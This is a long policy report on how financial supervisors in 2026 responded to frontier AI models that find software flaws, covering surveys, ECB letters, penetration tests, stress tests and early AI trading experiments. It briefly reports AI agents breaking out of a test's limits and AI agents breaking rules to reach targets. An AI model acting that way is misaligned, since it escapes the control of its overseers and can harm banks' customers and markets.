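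Bailey gave several reasons not to overstate the danger. Success in a simulated network did not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target. The best models still struggled to work persistently and covertly in realistic conditions, and they were expensive to use at scale. Developers also restricted access to their most powerful versions. He warned that these limits might not last, and AISI's December results have since weakened the points about cost and restricted access. The point about well-defended targets still holds, because AISI's hardest range had no active defenders.

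The Bank was also considering measures that would be useful whether an attacker had Mythos Preview, a cheaper model or no AI at all, so they didn't depend on measuring the threat precisely. One was for firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment, in case an attacker had corrupted the originals. Another was a stand-in facility to provide a minimum level of service while a firm recovered.

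### How a supervisor could check the evidence

Developer briefings were valuable mainly because they came early. Officials warned the largest American banks on the day of the announcement, before AISI had published any results on the model. The briefings were enough to justify a simple precaution, such as telling banks to look for flaws in their systems, but they would be a poor basis for a burdensome or lasting rule because the developers chose what to include and nobody else could examine the information.

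Anthropic chose its partners and decided what to tell officials about its own model. It also had an interest in stressing the danger. The banks, by contrast, may prefer to emphasize their progress in fixing flaws, because reporting hundreds of serious ones invites questions from their supervisors.

A supervisor checking a claim that a model had found many serious flaws in banks would need the full results, including the false alarms and the searches that found nothing. It would also need to know which version of the model the bank used, with which safeguards, and how much computing power and staff time the search took. Independent specialists could then confirm a sample of the flaws, which matters because Mythos Preview often overrated the severity of the flaws it found in open-source software.

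The supervisor would also need a comparison with an older model. If specialists gave the older model the same code, harness and budget, and it found nearly the same flaws, the new model would have added little. Without this comparison, a bank that searches its code thoroughly for the first time may credit the new model for finding flaws that any careful search would have revealed.

To assess the risk to financial stability, the supervisor would have to combine the banks' results. Suppose five banks each report 200 serious flaws. If every flaw is in a bank's own code, there are 1,000 different flaws, and each threatens one bank. If each bank's list includes the same 150 flaws in a supplier's product that all five use, there are only 400 different flaws, but 150 of them expose all five banks at once. The second case is much more dangerous for the financial system. No bank can tell from its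 own list which case applies, and a developer may not see the lists at all.

A supervisor could do this with its existing staff and information from banks, but testing the model would require access to it. No financial supervisor is publicly known to have run Mythos Preview or a later restricted model itself. The US Treasury asked for access in April, but it is a finance ministry and wanted to use the model to find flaws. Warsh also talked about protecting the Federal Reserve's own systems and the banks, not about evaluating the model. Bailey said the Bank of England was learning from the new models' capabilities and talking directly to AI companies, which could mean anything from a demonstration to hands-on use.

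Testing the public version of Fable 5 would not solve the problem, because it has safeguards. AISI comes closest to what supervisors need, since it tests models with the safeguards off and advises the Bank. But it does not have copies of banks' systems, and banks would be reluctant to hand them over for the reasons the Forum's members gave. A joint test would let each side keep its secrets. AISI would run the model on an isolated copy of the bank's systems inside the bank, and the supervisor would see the results. Organisations have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 since November, and a central bank could presumably do so, but Anthropic would decide whether it qualified.

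## Surveys, supervisory letters and inspections of financial firms

A central bank may have to apply to an AI company before it can use a restricted model, but it can demand information from any bank it supervises. Supervisors therefore devoted much of their work on frontier AI in 2026 to asking firms how exposed they were and telling them to address it. Supervisors can survey hundreds of firms at once, but they have to take most of the answers on trust. Inspections let them examine a bank's servers directly, though they can inspect only a few banks at a time.

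### The UK survey of AI in finance

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. They published the latest results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The 196 respondents were banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures alongside those from two years earlier.

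| Finding | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of highly material AI systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The last row matters most for financial stability because outside companies now provide more than half of the AI systems that firms consider highly material, so a supplier's failure is more likely to affect something important. The regulators warned that the two surveys had different respondents and a different scope, which could explain part of the increase.

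Firms also depend on a small number of suppliers. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. This figure is a sign of concentration, but it counts a contract for storing old files the same as one for running payments, so a supervisor could not use it to work out how likely several banks are to fail together. Limited transparency into suppliers' systems is also a problem, and 34% of firms named it as a major constraint on using outside AI.

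On cyber risk, 57% of respondents rated the current danger of attackers exploiting AI-related threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given an agent broad autonomy.

According to Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, the survey was voluntary and the regulators encouraged all firms to complete it. Firms with an AI team are more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI, so the sample does not reliably represent the whole sector. To illustrate with invented figures, if 200 of 1,000 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, but only 40% of the firms that did not respond used it, the true share would be 49%. The Bank and the FCA accept that their results describe only the firms that took part.

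Some answers also show that supervisors cannot judge how well a firm controls its AI by asking only about its policies. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks, or periodic reviews of their systems.

### Gaps in the data on AI adoption

Other countries have similar problems. In October 2025 the FSB published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, which found that authorities' monitoring of AI was still at an early stage. Authorities lacked data, defined AI differently, and had trouble judging how critical a particular AI service was to the firms using it. The FSB proposed indicators that authorities could use, particularly of firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers.

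AI adoption figures can be hard to compare because one authority may count a fraud filter from 2015 as AI while another counts only language models. They may also cover different types of firms. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a November briefing for euro-area finance ministers, reports that more than 90% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI tools. That is close to the UK's 86%, but the ECB's figure covers only large banks, while the UK's includes insurers and investment firms.

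Better data on AI adoption would still miss much of the cyber risk, because attackers can use AI against a bank that uses none. Adoption surveys are more useful for assessing another risk, that many firms will come to rely on the same few AI companies.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE Systemic Risk Survey results H1 2026* (2026) reports that perceptions of cyber risk were broadly stable compared with recent rounds. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview shortly after the Bank of England collected those answers. The Bank runs the survey twice a year, so anyone relying on it alone would have waited months to learn whether firms' views had changed.

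### The UK joint statement and the FCA's review

On 15 May the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed.

The statement covers five areas. Boards should understand the risk well enough to set a direction and fund it, including the cost of systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should be able to rank and fix more vulnerabilities, faster, and to deal with those in software from suppliers and open-source projects. They should limit what an attacker could reach and consider automated defences that work as fast as attackers do. They should also be able to recover quickly. The authorities also suggested checking whether the firm had suitable insurance.

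In a note at the end of the statement, the authorities say they did not intend to introduce new expectations. They told firms a good deal about their thinking but did not ask them to send anything back, so they learned nothing about the firms from the statement.

The FCA got some of that information through a multi-firm review, in which a supervisor examines the same issue at several firms and compares the results. Crisanto and colleagues summarise its main finding as a widening gap between the vulnerabilities firms were discovering and their ability to deal with them. In early September the FCA added that frontier AI was "exposing existing cyber- and operational resilience weaknesses", according to Out-Law News' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder*.

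### The European Central Bank's letter

The ECB went further than the UK authorities and asked for a written answer by a fixed date. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks. The request covered the European units of the American banks JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

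In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) asks each bank to assess how the changing threat affects it and to draw up an action plan with funding, named responsibilities and deadlines. She calls the change a long-term shift that does not depend on any single AI tool. This framing was sensible, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while the banks were still writing their plans.

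An annex sets out what the plans should cover. Banks first need to identify their IT assets, including suppliers' software and open-source components, because they cannot patch software they do not know they have. They should then protect internet-facing systems, followed by cloud and in-house systems, especially critical internal ones and those that provide security. The ECB also wants banks to prepare for more frequent patching and to write the faster pace into their contracts with IT suppliers.

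The longer-term part of the plan assumes that attackers will get in. Banks should divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, keep checking the identity of users and devices, and replace outdated technology or surround it with extra controls. They should also test their crisis plans and backups against fast attacks on many systems at once.

The banks had just under four months, until 31 October, to submit their plans. Each plan went to the bank's Joint Supervisory Team, the group of ECB and national officials that oversees the bank. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans in what it calls a horizontal analysis and shares the conclusions with the banks. On 9 November the ECB said it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and examples of good practice.

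Comparing the plans could reveal shared weaknesses that no single bank can see. If 40 banks name the same software supplier as the main obstacle to faster patching, the ECB can pursue the problem. But Buch asked banks to review their own measures and tolerance thresholds, and did not set a common measure such as the number of days a bank takes to install a critical patch. One bank may therefore promise to repair "critical" flaws in two days and another in ten, while each defines "critical" differently.

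A plan also describes only what a bank intends to do. Buch told banks to promptly address weaknesses that the ECB had found in earlier inspections, targeted reviews and its 2024 cyber stress test. Some banks had evidently known about problems for a long time without fixing them, so there is reason for caution about their new promises.

In the letter, Buch also postponed the ECB's annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up bank staff, and offered to adjust inspections and some older repair work case by case. The people who answer a supervisor's questions about patching are often the same people who manage the patches. In a letter of 26 May, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body, had welcomed the ECB's offer of short-term relief so that its members could concentrate on urgent repairs. Because of the postponement, the ECB will have to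 judge the plans without fresh answers to its standard questions.

### Six other jurisdictions

The table compares practice in six jurisdictions, mostly from the survey of official responses by Crisanto and colleagues.

| Jurisdiction | What authorities told firms | How they exchange information with firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Federal Reserve stressed flexibility for banks in how they adopt AI. New York's financial regulator issued guidance on extra measures for periods of heightened threat | Regular contact between supervisors and banks of all sizes, which the Fed's vice chair for supervision called for |
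| Australia | The prudential and securities regulators each wrote to firms, and the prudential regulator later urged a faster response | Joint industry roundtables, followed by published findings and a checklist for boards |
| Canada | The banking supervisor issued two technology risk bulletins and expects boards to get timely information they can act on | Industry outreach on good practice, which led to a framework for responsible AI adoption |
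| Hong Kong | The monetary authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attackers work at machine speed | A task force of public and private experts that shares intelligence on threats |
| Japan | The financial regulator and the central bank formally asked firms to take short-term measures | A working group with financial firms, technology companies and government agencies |
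| Singapore | The monetary authority is developing guidance with the banks' association | A joint task force that shares ways to use AI in defence |

The authorities give much the same advice, but they differ in how much they learn from banks in return. Crisanto and colleagues do not mention any of the six authorities requiring every large bank to submit a plan by a fixed date, as the ECB did. Roundtables and task forces produce frank conversation and spread useful ideas, but they are less suited to identifying banks that are doing badly, since those banks may stay away or say little.

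The contrast was greatest with the United States. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that American regulators had set no formal expectations by the end of May. The following week, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, including the banking system. She still wanted banks to be free to adopt AI in ways that suit their business. An executive order also set up a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate efforts to find, check and patch flaws across critical infrastructure. Bowman's approach suits a country with thousands of small banks, for which a long plan might be mostly paperwork, but makes it harder to know which of them have acted.

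A large bank that operates in all these places gets similar advice from several supervisors and may have to document the same repair in several formats. A small domestic bank deals with fewer supervisors but also has fewer staff to read what they send.

### What inspectors can check

A bank can honestly give a wrong answer if its records are incomplete. Suppose its inventory lists 800 computers and it patches 760 of them within a week, so it reports a rate of 95%. If it actually has 1,000 computers, because nobody recorded the 200 it acquired in a merger, the true rate is 76%, and the unrecorded machines are probably the oldest. An inspector can find them by scanning the network and comparing the results with the inventory.

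The ECB's assessments look much worse than the firms' accounts of themselves. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the latest annual supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of banks and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. In this review, supervisors combine what a bank reports with inspections and their own judgement. In April, by contrast, the British industry group CMORG declared its sector "prepared", although the two statements concern different banks.

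The 92% figure needs careful interpretation because thorough inspectors will find something wrong at almost any bank, and one overdue document may count as a deficiency. The poor scores are more worrying because they reflect a judgement about the bank's overall position. The lower figure of 23% from South Korea's inspections after the autumn attacks does not show that Korean firms are safer, since the Korean authorities inspected many kinds of firm and may have used a narrower checklist.

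Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has created a division for what it calls "IT spotlight" inspections. These have a narrow target and take far less time than a full inspection, so BaFin can use them to respond to a new threat or incident. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* adds that BaFin has given more of its resources to overseeing cyber risk.

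If a spotlight inspection takes a quarter as long as a full review, a team that could visit 20 banks a year can visit 80. An inspection that targets patching will miss problems elsewhere, such as a weak backup system. Visiting more banks seems worth that loss when models improve every few months, provided that BaFin still carries out some full reviews. A short visit can also test whether a bank answered a questionnaire accurately, which helps BaFin judge the answers from banks it does not visit.

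The quality of an inspection depends on the inspectors' expertise. In April, Verena Ross, chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), said that EU and national supervisors needed to "up our game" to examine what firms were doing. Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing* (2026) reports that she also wanted more expertise for overseeing critical suppliers. Supervisors compete with banks and AI companies for people with this expertise.

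It makes sense for supervisors to use cheap surveys to decide what to inspect, and to use inspections to check how reliable the survey answers are. They have long assessed loans and capital this way. Patching is harder to assess because the facts change every day, and a bank that passed an inspection in March may have hundreds of new flaws to repair by April.

### Whether existing rules are enough

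In a September paper for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, Crisanto and colleagues found authorities agreeing that existing rules provide a solid foundation if firms apply them faster. There is a good case for this, since most attacks still exploit known weaknesses. New rules might also take years to write, and one designed around Mythos Preview would already look outdated.

Still, agreement among authorities is not strong evidence that they are right. The paper compares what they said and did in the first few months, not whether banks became safer. A supervisor facing a sudden threat will also naturally start with the powers it already has. Crisanto and colleagues do allow for some additions. Firms that use autonomous AI need records of what their agents do, limits on what the agents can access, human approval for important actions, and a reliable way to stop the agents. The paper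 concludes that authorities should close the remaining gaps and invest in their own expertise.

The ESRB's warning that no fully effective remedy exists is partly about a different problem, so it contradicts this view less than it seems to. The ESRB is concerned with the danger that remains even when firms follow the rules. For example, a rule can require a bank to install a patch within a day, but the bank still depends on its supplier to write the patch. The ESRB did not ask for a new set of rules for banks, and Osborne Clarke's *ESRB Warning ESRB/2026/3* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the result as stronger supervisory expectations without new legal duties.

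In *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and markets, call EU law, including the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a "solid foundation". DORA governs how financial firms manage technology risk. The ESAs still worry that the speed and scale of new AI tools could undermine firms' resilience.

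The main disagreement is over what applying the rules faster would involve. In guidance issued in June, CMORG anticipates that repair times will shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. But in Verizon's latest study, which covers many industries, the median time to patch had grown to about six weeks. To cut patching time from six weeks to one day, a bank needs automated testing, newer systems and more freedom to take services offline.

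That freedom can conflict with the way supervisors usually judge banks. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that faster patching will require supervisors to tolerate more planned downtime and to treat it as responsible security practice, not as a failure. Its members would benefit from a more lenient approach, but the argument is sound, because many banks cannot patch immediately without interrupting service. Supervisors may therefore need to change how they enforce the rules even if the rules stay the same.

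The Bank of England's position has shifted during the year. On 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six days later. In May the UK authorities were still reinforcing existing messages, but the Bank and its Prudential Regulation Authority now plan a consultation on technology risk that will consider frontier AI. UK Finance describes this as the Bank's main forward-looking commitment on the subject. The consultation could lead to new requirements or clarify existing ones.

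By December, criticism in Europe had become blunter. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

The complaint about speed is partly justified. Seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the ECB's assessment of the banks' plans, and OpenAI and Anthropic released several stronger models in that time. The ECB could have tracked a rough early measure while it waited for the plans, for example by asking every bank how many critical flaws it had left open for more than 30 days. This would also have tempted some banks to rush their repairs or classify fewer flaws as critical.

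Poor patching by technology companies is a stronger objection to the view that existing rules suffice. In her July letter, Buch told banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced IT services. This gives a large bank a reason to press its suppliers, but a small bank has little influence over a global cloud company and cannot fix its software. EU authorities can oversee some suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 technology companies as critical third parties under DORA. In April, Ross declined to say whether AI providers could be added to the list.

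## Penetration tests, stress tests and crisis exercises

Even if a bank cannot make its suppliers patch faster, it can find out what would happen if an attack succeeded. Supervisors have three main ways to help. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a firm's live systems. In a cyber stress test, firms assume an attack has succeeded and show how they would recover. In a crisis exercise, people from many firms and authorities act out an emergency together and make the decisions it would require.

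| Design | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Whether a skilled attacker can get into one firm, and whether the firm notices | The effect on other firms |
| Cyber stress test | How long services would be down, and who would suffer | Whether the attack could have succeeded |
| Crisis exercise | Whether the plans of different firms and authorities fit together | Whether the technology would work as people assume |

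### Attacks on live systems

CBEST, the UK's penetration testing scheme, dates from 2014. According to IT Pro's *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*, it was originally meant to give a "direct readout" of a firm's ability to withstand the attacks most likely to harm financial stability.

The regulators and the firm first agree on which services matter most, such as sending large payments, and which systems support them. An intelligence company then studies who might attack the firm and how those attackers currently work. Testers use its findings to carry out a realistic attack, normally without telling the staff who guard the network, partly to see whether they notice. A few people inside the firm know about the test and can stop it. The testers do no deliberate damage, so they might prove they reached a payment server by retrieving an agreed file from it. Afterwards the firm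 plans its repairs and its supervisor follows up on them. The process takes months.

The EU equivalent is TIBER-EU, which the ECB and national central banks published in 2018. Authorities could choose whether to adopt it. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, made threat-led penetration tests compulsory for the firms that authorities select. These firms must normally undergo a test at least every three years, and the active attack must last at least 12 weeks. The testers and defenders then review the attack together so that the defenders learn what they missed. TIBER-EU now serves as the practical guide to these tests.

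A bank operating in several countries could face nearly the same simulated attack several times, so the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows for joint tests with foreign regulators. Hong Kong's monetary authority introduced intelligence-led attack simulations for banks in 2016 and plans a further testing framework. American regulators rely more on discussion. According to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, they encourage tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a hypothetical attack.

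CBEST results have been rather repetitive. The UK regulators' latest annual summary, published in January 2026, describes gaps in firms' defences, "some of them foundational", according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, highlights a warning that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* had already stressed basic security, and noted that it was doing so "again". This repetition suggests that firms learn little from reading about other firms' tests. It does not show that the tested firms failed to improve, because different firms take the test each year.

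A clean test result is also weaker evidence of security than it looks, especially if attackers can use cheap AI agents. Suppose a bank's network has 200 possible ways in, two of which are open, and a human team has time to try ten. If the team picks at random, it has about a 10% chance of finding an open one. Agents that try 150 have about a 94% chance. Good testers don't pick at random, so the real gap is smaller, but a bank that passed a test of ten routes may still fail against attackers who can try nearly all of them.

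### Impact tolerance and a payment deadline

Once an attacker gets in, the bank needs to restore its services quickly. UK regulators ask firms to set an impact tolerance, which is the maximum acceptable disruption to an important service. The Bank of England's *Building the UK financial sector’s operational resilience* (2018) proposed that boards set these limits and test whether the firm can stay within them. For companies that run payment and settlement systems, the limit is the point beyond which disruption would threaten financial stability, as a Bank of England official explains in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*.

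The Bank's Financial Policy Committee set a tolerance for the whole system in 2021. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, describe it as the ability to make payments by the end of the day they are due.

An invented bank shows what this requires. Its payment service fails at 9 a.m. with 36,000 payments left to send that day. The payment system closes at 6 p.m., and the bank can send 6,000 payments an hour. Then:

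latest safe restart = closing time − (payments waiting ÷ payments sent per hour)

The queue takes six hours to clear, so the bank has to restart by noon, three hours after the failure. Suppose its staff need two hours to find out what happened, three to rebuild the servers and two to check the records. The service restarts at 4 p.m., and the bank sends 12,000 payments before the system closes. The other 24,000 are late, so the bank misses the tolerance by a wide margin even though it restored its service the same day.

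Besides making repairs faster, a bank can identify in advance which payments matter most to the rest of the system. If there are 3,000 of them, the bank can send them all in the first half hour after it restarts. It could also send some payments through a different payment system, if that system has room for them.

The disruption in this example gets much worse if the same attack hits three banks that use the same contractor to rebuild their servers, and the contractor can work for only one bank at a time. The first bank restarts at 4 p.m., the second at 7 p.m. and the third at 10 p.m., so two of the three send nothing more that day. Each bank could have tested its own recovery and found the same seven hours, because a test at one bank would not include the wait for the contractor to finish at another.

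### The Bank of England's tests of 2022 and 2024

The Bank of England has used cyber stress tests to look for problems of this sort. In the 2022 test's scenario, a criminal helped by an insider altered the recipient details on retail payments at two firms at once, and the firms discovered it outside business hours. Large and small firms volunteered to work through the scenario on paper. There was no pass mark, and the Bank did not examine whether the firms' defences would have stopped the attack.

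This scenario exposed a flaw in the tolerance, because a bank could restart on time with altered account details and would then send its customers' money to the thief. The Financial Policy Committee therefore changed the tolerance in March 2023. It now allows for cases in which rushing to meet the deadline would do more harm than missing it, or in which a firm has to wait for a third party to recover. The change was sensible, but it makes the standard harder to enforce, because a supervisor now has to judge whether a bank had a good reason for missing the deadline.

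Breeden and Mackinnon drew mostly practical lessons from the test. Firms need a source of clean data to restore from, and the companies that run payment systems will probably be the main providers. Firms should check that any alternative payment route has enough capacity. They should also prepare to extend overdrafts or hand out emergency cash when payments fail, and agree on who can make decisions for the industry at night or on a weekend.

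The 2024 test moved to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. According to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), participants modelled a suspected attack on trade settlement, a confirmed one and one that lasted longer. Even a suspected attack can stop trades from settling if other firms disconnect from the settlement system as a precaution.

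Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that firms modelled the scenario and planned their own responses well, but did not fully understand the committee's tolerance or how their troubles could turn into financial instability. This is a significant weakness, since the tolerance had existed for three years by then. Retail payments can be sent another way, but Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) notes that wholesale payments can be so complex and specialised that firms may have no substitute route for them.

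During a cyber attack, a bank that prioritises the payments most important to financial stability has to make other customers wait, which may conflict with its duty under UK rules to treat customers fairly. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* records that the FCA confirmed how this duty applies when firms set such priorities.

### The European Central Bank's test of 2024

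The ECB's only cyber stress test so far covered far more banks. According to The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps*, 109 banks had to respond, from January 2024, to a scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and an attack had severely affected the databases of their core systems. They all answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, and for 81 of them the evidence was closer to that of a survey. ECB (2024) reports that the other 28 underwent more extensive testing. These banks had to actually recover their systems and show that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them.

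The ECB announced in July 2024 that its cyber security test had found that banks had response and recovery frameworks but still needed to improve in some areas. It made specific recommendations to each bank and did not change capital requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB's Cyber Security Test Shows 'Room for Improvement' for Banks* (2024). Leaving capital requirements unchanged was reasonable, because extra capital does not help a bank restore a database, but it also meant that a bank with poor results faced little immediate penalty. Two years later, Buch was still telling banks to address weaknesses the test had revealed.

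The ECB's test let it compare 109 banks on the same problem. But each bank had to recover from damage to its own databases, so the ECB could learn little about the delays that would follow if several banks needed the same contractor at once. The Bank of England's tests focused more on how one firm's decisions affect another, but they relied on firms' own modelling.

### Exercises with many participants

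Crisis exercises are the best way to find out whether plans that work on their own also work together. The FCA and the Ministry of Defence ran one for about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence in their Defence, Security and Resilience Lab. The scenario combined false satellite navigation signals, damage to several undersea cables and a cyber attack on a cable landing station. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in December that many of the plans firms had designed on their own failed once the simulated attack began, according to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026).

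Firms understood their own weaknesses but were less sure of those they shared with competitors. Two banks may buy communications from different companies whose cables follow the same route, and both may plan to switch to the same backup provider. The FCA therefore asked each firm to check that its backup could cope if competitors all turned to the same provider at once. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party.

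Firms in the exercise also wanted more certainty about the threats before spending more on defence, which Rathi called an instinct to delay. His criticism is reasonable, since firms may not be certain about a new kind of attack until it happens. However, "fell apart" is a regulator's summary of a private exercise. It doesn't include the number of plans that failed, and a firm cannot tell from it how much more to spend.

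In October, CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider. On 20 October, a power failure in Google Cloud's London region disrupted Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, the last three of which belong to the same group. The outage supports the choice of scenario because an electrical fault at one supplier disrupted three separate banking groups without any attacker being involved.

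These exercises can rely on untested claims. A chief executive can say that the bank will move to its backup site within two hours, and the exercise continues on that basis without anyone attempting the move. A penetration test or an actual recovery can show that the move takes nine hours, so supervisors need more than one kind of test.

### The plans of November 2026

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, the Bank of England said it would include a frontier AI scenario in the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), the new name for its cyber stress tests, according to Business Quarter. The Bank will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. In the regulators' research, 88% of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI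 to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) said testing would probably have to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at several firms and to failures that spread through technology supply chains. Firms are supposed to prepare for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and frontier AI may make faster and more widespread attacks plausible. A bank that planned for one failed data centre may need to plan for a failure that also affects its competitors and the contractor they share.

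The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. UK Finance said in July that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for both CBEST and STAR-FS, a related scheme in which firms take more of the lead. The update could simply add new intelligence about attackers, or it could involve testers using AI agents themselves. Agents would make the test more realistic and cover more attack routes, but they would be working on systems that hold real customers' money. AISI and OpenAI have both had agents break out of the limits of a test, so a bank would want very firm controls before running one on its payment servers.

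The Bank scheduled an exercise for December 2026 for the financial authorities themselves to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The rehearsal is useful because Bailey had told Parliament in July that responsibility was shared and had named nobody as in charge of the response. Shared responsibility is harder when three banks fail in one morning and somebody has to decide which to help first, though it may work well enough for a slow problem.

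The promised consultation on technology risk also opened in November. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), a weekly bulletin by the NCSC's chief technology officer, gives its title as "Cyber risk and resilience management". The regulators propose guidance on how existing requirements for governance, operational risk, resilience and third parties apply to cyber security, rather than new rules. This settles a question that was open in the summer. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) highlights the advice that the board should be responsible for cyber security. Firms can respond until 26 February 2027, so the final guidance will come well after the release of several more models.

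### Slow tests and fast models

The Bank of England's current stress test, CORST26, will take about 15 months from launch to published findings. The Bank launched it in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and will publish the findings in summer 2027. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held throughout, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about ninefold over that period. On the same timetable, the findings of the 2027 test, the first to include frontier AI, would appear in summer 2028, and testing under DORA follows an even slower three-year cycle.

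Improvements in attackers' models matter less for tests of recovery than they seem to, because a bank that takes 30 hours to restore its main database takes 30 hours whichever model the attacker used. CORST26's scenario of cloud and third-party failure is still relevant, as Google's power failure showed. But the assumptions around it go out of date, such as how many firms fail together, whether the backups survive and how much warning anyone gets. The Bank could run the same scenario at several levels of severity, for example with two, five and ten firms down, so that the results remain usable if attackers improve faster than expected.

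A pass on a penetration test loses its value much faster than a failure. If testers find an unguarded server in March, it is still a danger in December unless somebody has fixed it. A test that finds nothing shows only that the bank withstood the methods used at the time. A supervisor should therefore be wary of a bank that cites a two-year-old pass as evidence that it is safe from today's models.

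The attacks of November 2026 suggest that old findings are still useful. In a post quoted by Whitehouse, the NCSC wrote of recent attacks by AI agents that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". CBEST keeps finding the same kinds of weakness. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost, and used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. A bank that had acted on the 2023 findings would probably have been better protected against such agents in 2026, although nobody had AI agents in mind in 2023.

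The present tests fall short on speed and volume. A CBEST test usually follows one attack, run by people at human speed, while the agents in the NCSC's account tried to exploit many organisations in quick succession and put some services out of action. A security team that can catch one careful intruder may be overwhelmed by 50 clumsy ones. Whitehouse also describes a scheme for simulated attacks on critical organisations, which the NCSC started in November. The scheme may add testing capacity, but more tests of the same kind would not fix the shortfall in speed and volume.

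Small, frequent tests would help more. A supervisor could ask each large bank to restore one core system from its backups every quarter and report how many hours it took. Whenever a much stronger AI model came out, the bank could also use an up-to-date model to attack an isolated copy of its network. Neither test would replace the large exercises, because a bank working alone cannot discover that it shares a contractor with two others. But the reported figure would never be more than three months old, so a bank whose recovery time rose from 20 hours to 30 would know long before the next stress test.

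## Experiments on AI in trading and customer dealings

Even if a bank recovers from every simulated attack, its AI can harm customers or the markets while working normally. Conduct supervisors deal with such harm, but they have little evidence from live markets about how language models behave as traders. Most of their usable evidence comes from experiments in simulated markets.

Researchers have focused on three dangers. Traders who rely on similar models may make the same mistake at once, trading programs may learn not to compete with one another, and AI agents may break rules to reach a target.

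### Herding and shared mistakes

Traders herd when they ignore their own information to follow the crowd, and enough herding can push a price far from the asset's value. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd. They repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, replacing the people with AI models.

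The asset starts at a price of 50. In the more realistic version, there is a 15% chance of news that makes it worth either 0 or 100. If there is news, informed traders get a private signal about its direction that is right 70% of the time. They also see all earlier trades, and say what they would do after a signal of good news and after a signal of bad news. Following the crowd can be profitable in this version because the market maker, who sets the price, does not know whether there has been any news and so adjusts the price slowly.

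In June 2026, Hansen and Lee (2026) presented results for the original instructions and for a variant with extra guidance on maximising profit.

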